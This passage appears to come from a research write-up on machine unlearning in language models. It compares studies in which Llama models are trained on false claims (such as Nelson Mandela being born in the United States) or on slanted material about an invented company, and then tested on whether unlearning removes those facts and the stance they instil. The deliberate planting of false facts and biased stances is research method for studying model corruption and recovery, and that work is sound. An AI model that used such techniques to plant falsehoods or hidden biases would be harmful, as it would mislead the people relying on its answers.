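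The slanted examples often mixed facts with judgements. One listed the return to the Paris climate agreement among Biden's initiatives, then added that critics saw such efforts as more about appearances than change. Such examples would suit the copy trained on both reports and posts. The copy trained only on posts would need answers such as "I wouldn't work with Halden" that don't mention what the company had done.

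### Do invented companies behave like real ones?

Deeb and Roger's corrected experiment on invented birth years suggested that facts a model learned in a late, brief round of training may be easier to remove than facts from its original training. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues compared the two cases directly in *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026). They used questions about cities that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 could already answer, and ranked the facts by how many Wikipedia pages covered their subjects and answers. They kept one version of the model as released and trained another further on the whole set of facts. They then had each version unlearn either the most or the least popular 5%.

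The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 by how far their wording overlapped with the correct answer:

| Facts and unlearning method | Model as released | Model trained further on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, gradient ascent | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.21 |
| Popular, negative preference optimisation | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.94 → 0.36 |
| Rare, gradient ascent | 0.69 → 0.48 | 0.99 → 0.35 |
| Rare, negative preference optimisation | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.99 → 0.43 |

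For popular facts, the same procedure improved the released model's answers and made the other model's much worse. Borisiuk and colleagues suggest that unlearning acted as extra training on familiar material for the released model. Since the score measures wording, some of the rise could also come from a change in phrasing. These results are for one training strength, and both models collapsed at high enough strengths.

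This is a serious problem for the invented-company design, because unlearning that works on an invented Halden might even strengthen the facts about a famous company. The comparison isn't exact, because the further training used facts the model already knew, whereas everything about an invented Halden would be new. Unlearning could also damage the stance more easily, because a hundred question-and-answer pairs may produce a shallower disapproval than years of news coverage.

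Researchers could reduce the problem by introducing Halden earlier. In another experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues moved documents from a later stretch of a model's original training to an earlier one, and the model learned more of the facts sooner. Researchers could similarly add documents about the invented company to an intermediate version of an open model, then run the rest of its ordinary training. The model would then learn Halden's facts during its original training, but each copy would take much longer to train.

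### Returning a model to an earlier state

Researchers can also compare a model with a copy saved before it was trained on the material. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning could return a model to that earlier state. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which correctly answered 65.8% of questions about 50 famous people. They trained it on 3,000 passages containing false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and then applied unlearning to those passages.

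The false facts lowered accuracy to between 44.5% and 61.5%, and accuracy usually fell further when the passages also contained unrelated true facts. Negative preference optimisation brought accuracy back to between 62.8% and 64.9%, although it used no documents with the correct answers. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy further every time. In one version of the experiment, negative preference optimisation restored the right answer to 73% of the questions the model had stopped answering correctly, while gradient ascent did so for 21%. Gradient ascent mostly replaced the false answer with a new wrong one.

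Recovery may have been unusually easy here because the researchers used the same kind of small add-on to the model for both the corruption and the unlearning. Accuracy also fell on similar questions about people the passages never mentioned, so the model may partly have learned a habit of answering such questions wrongly, which would be easier to undo than many separate false facts. After a broader corruption that put the famous people's names into unrelated Wikipedia passages, no method restored much.

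Rezaei and colleagues measured only facts, but they suggest extending the method to deliberately added bias. To add a stance measure, researchers could record a model's stance on a company, train the model on neutral reports of a spill that never happened, and then have it unlearn those reports. They would measure the stance and the facts at all three stages, and calculate for each

recovery = (score after unlearning − score after the reports) / (original score − score after the reports)

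In the most heavily corrupted version of RESTOR, factual accuracy fell from 65.8% to 44.5% and then rose to 63.9%, regaining 91% of the loss. Suppose the stance score fell from 0.30 to −0.40 and then rose only to −0.30, regaining 14% of the loss. If the model also passed the indirect checks, and unlearning unrelated passages had little effect, then the model would have lost the false reports but kept most of the disapproval they had caused.

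The test should use a company that the model favours at the start. If the company's original score were zero, a model that had returned to its earlier view would look the same as one that had stopped giving usable answers. With a starting score of 0.30, the damaged model would score near zero and the restored one near 0.30.
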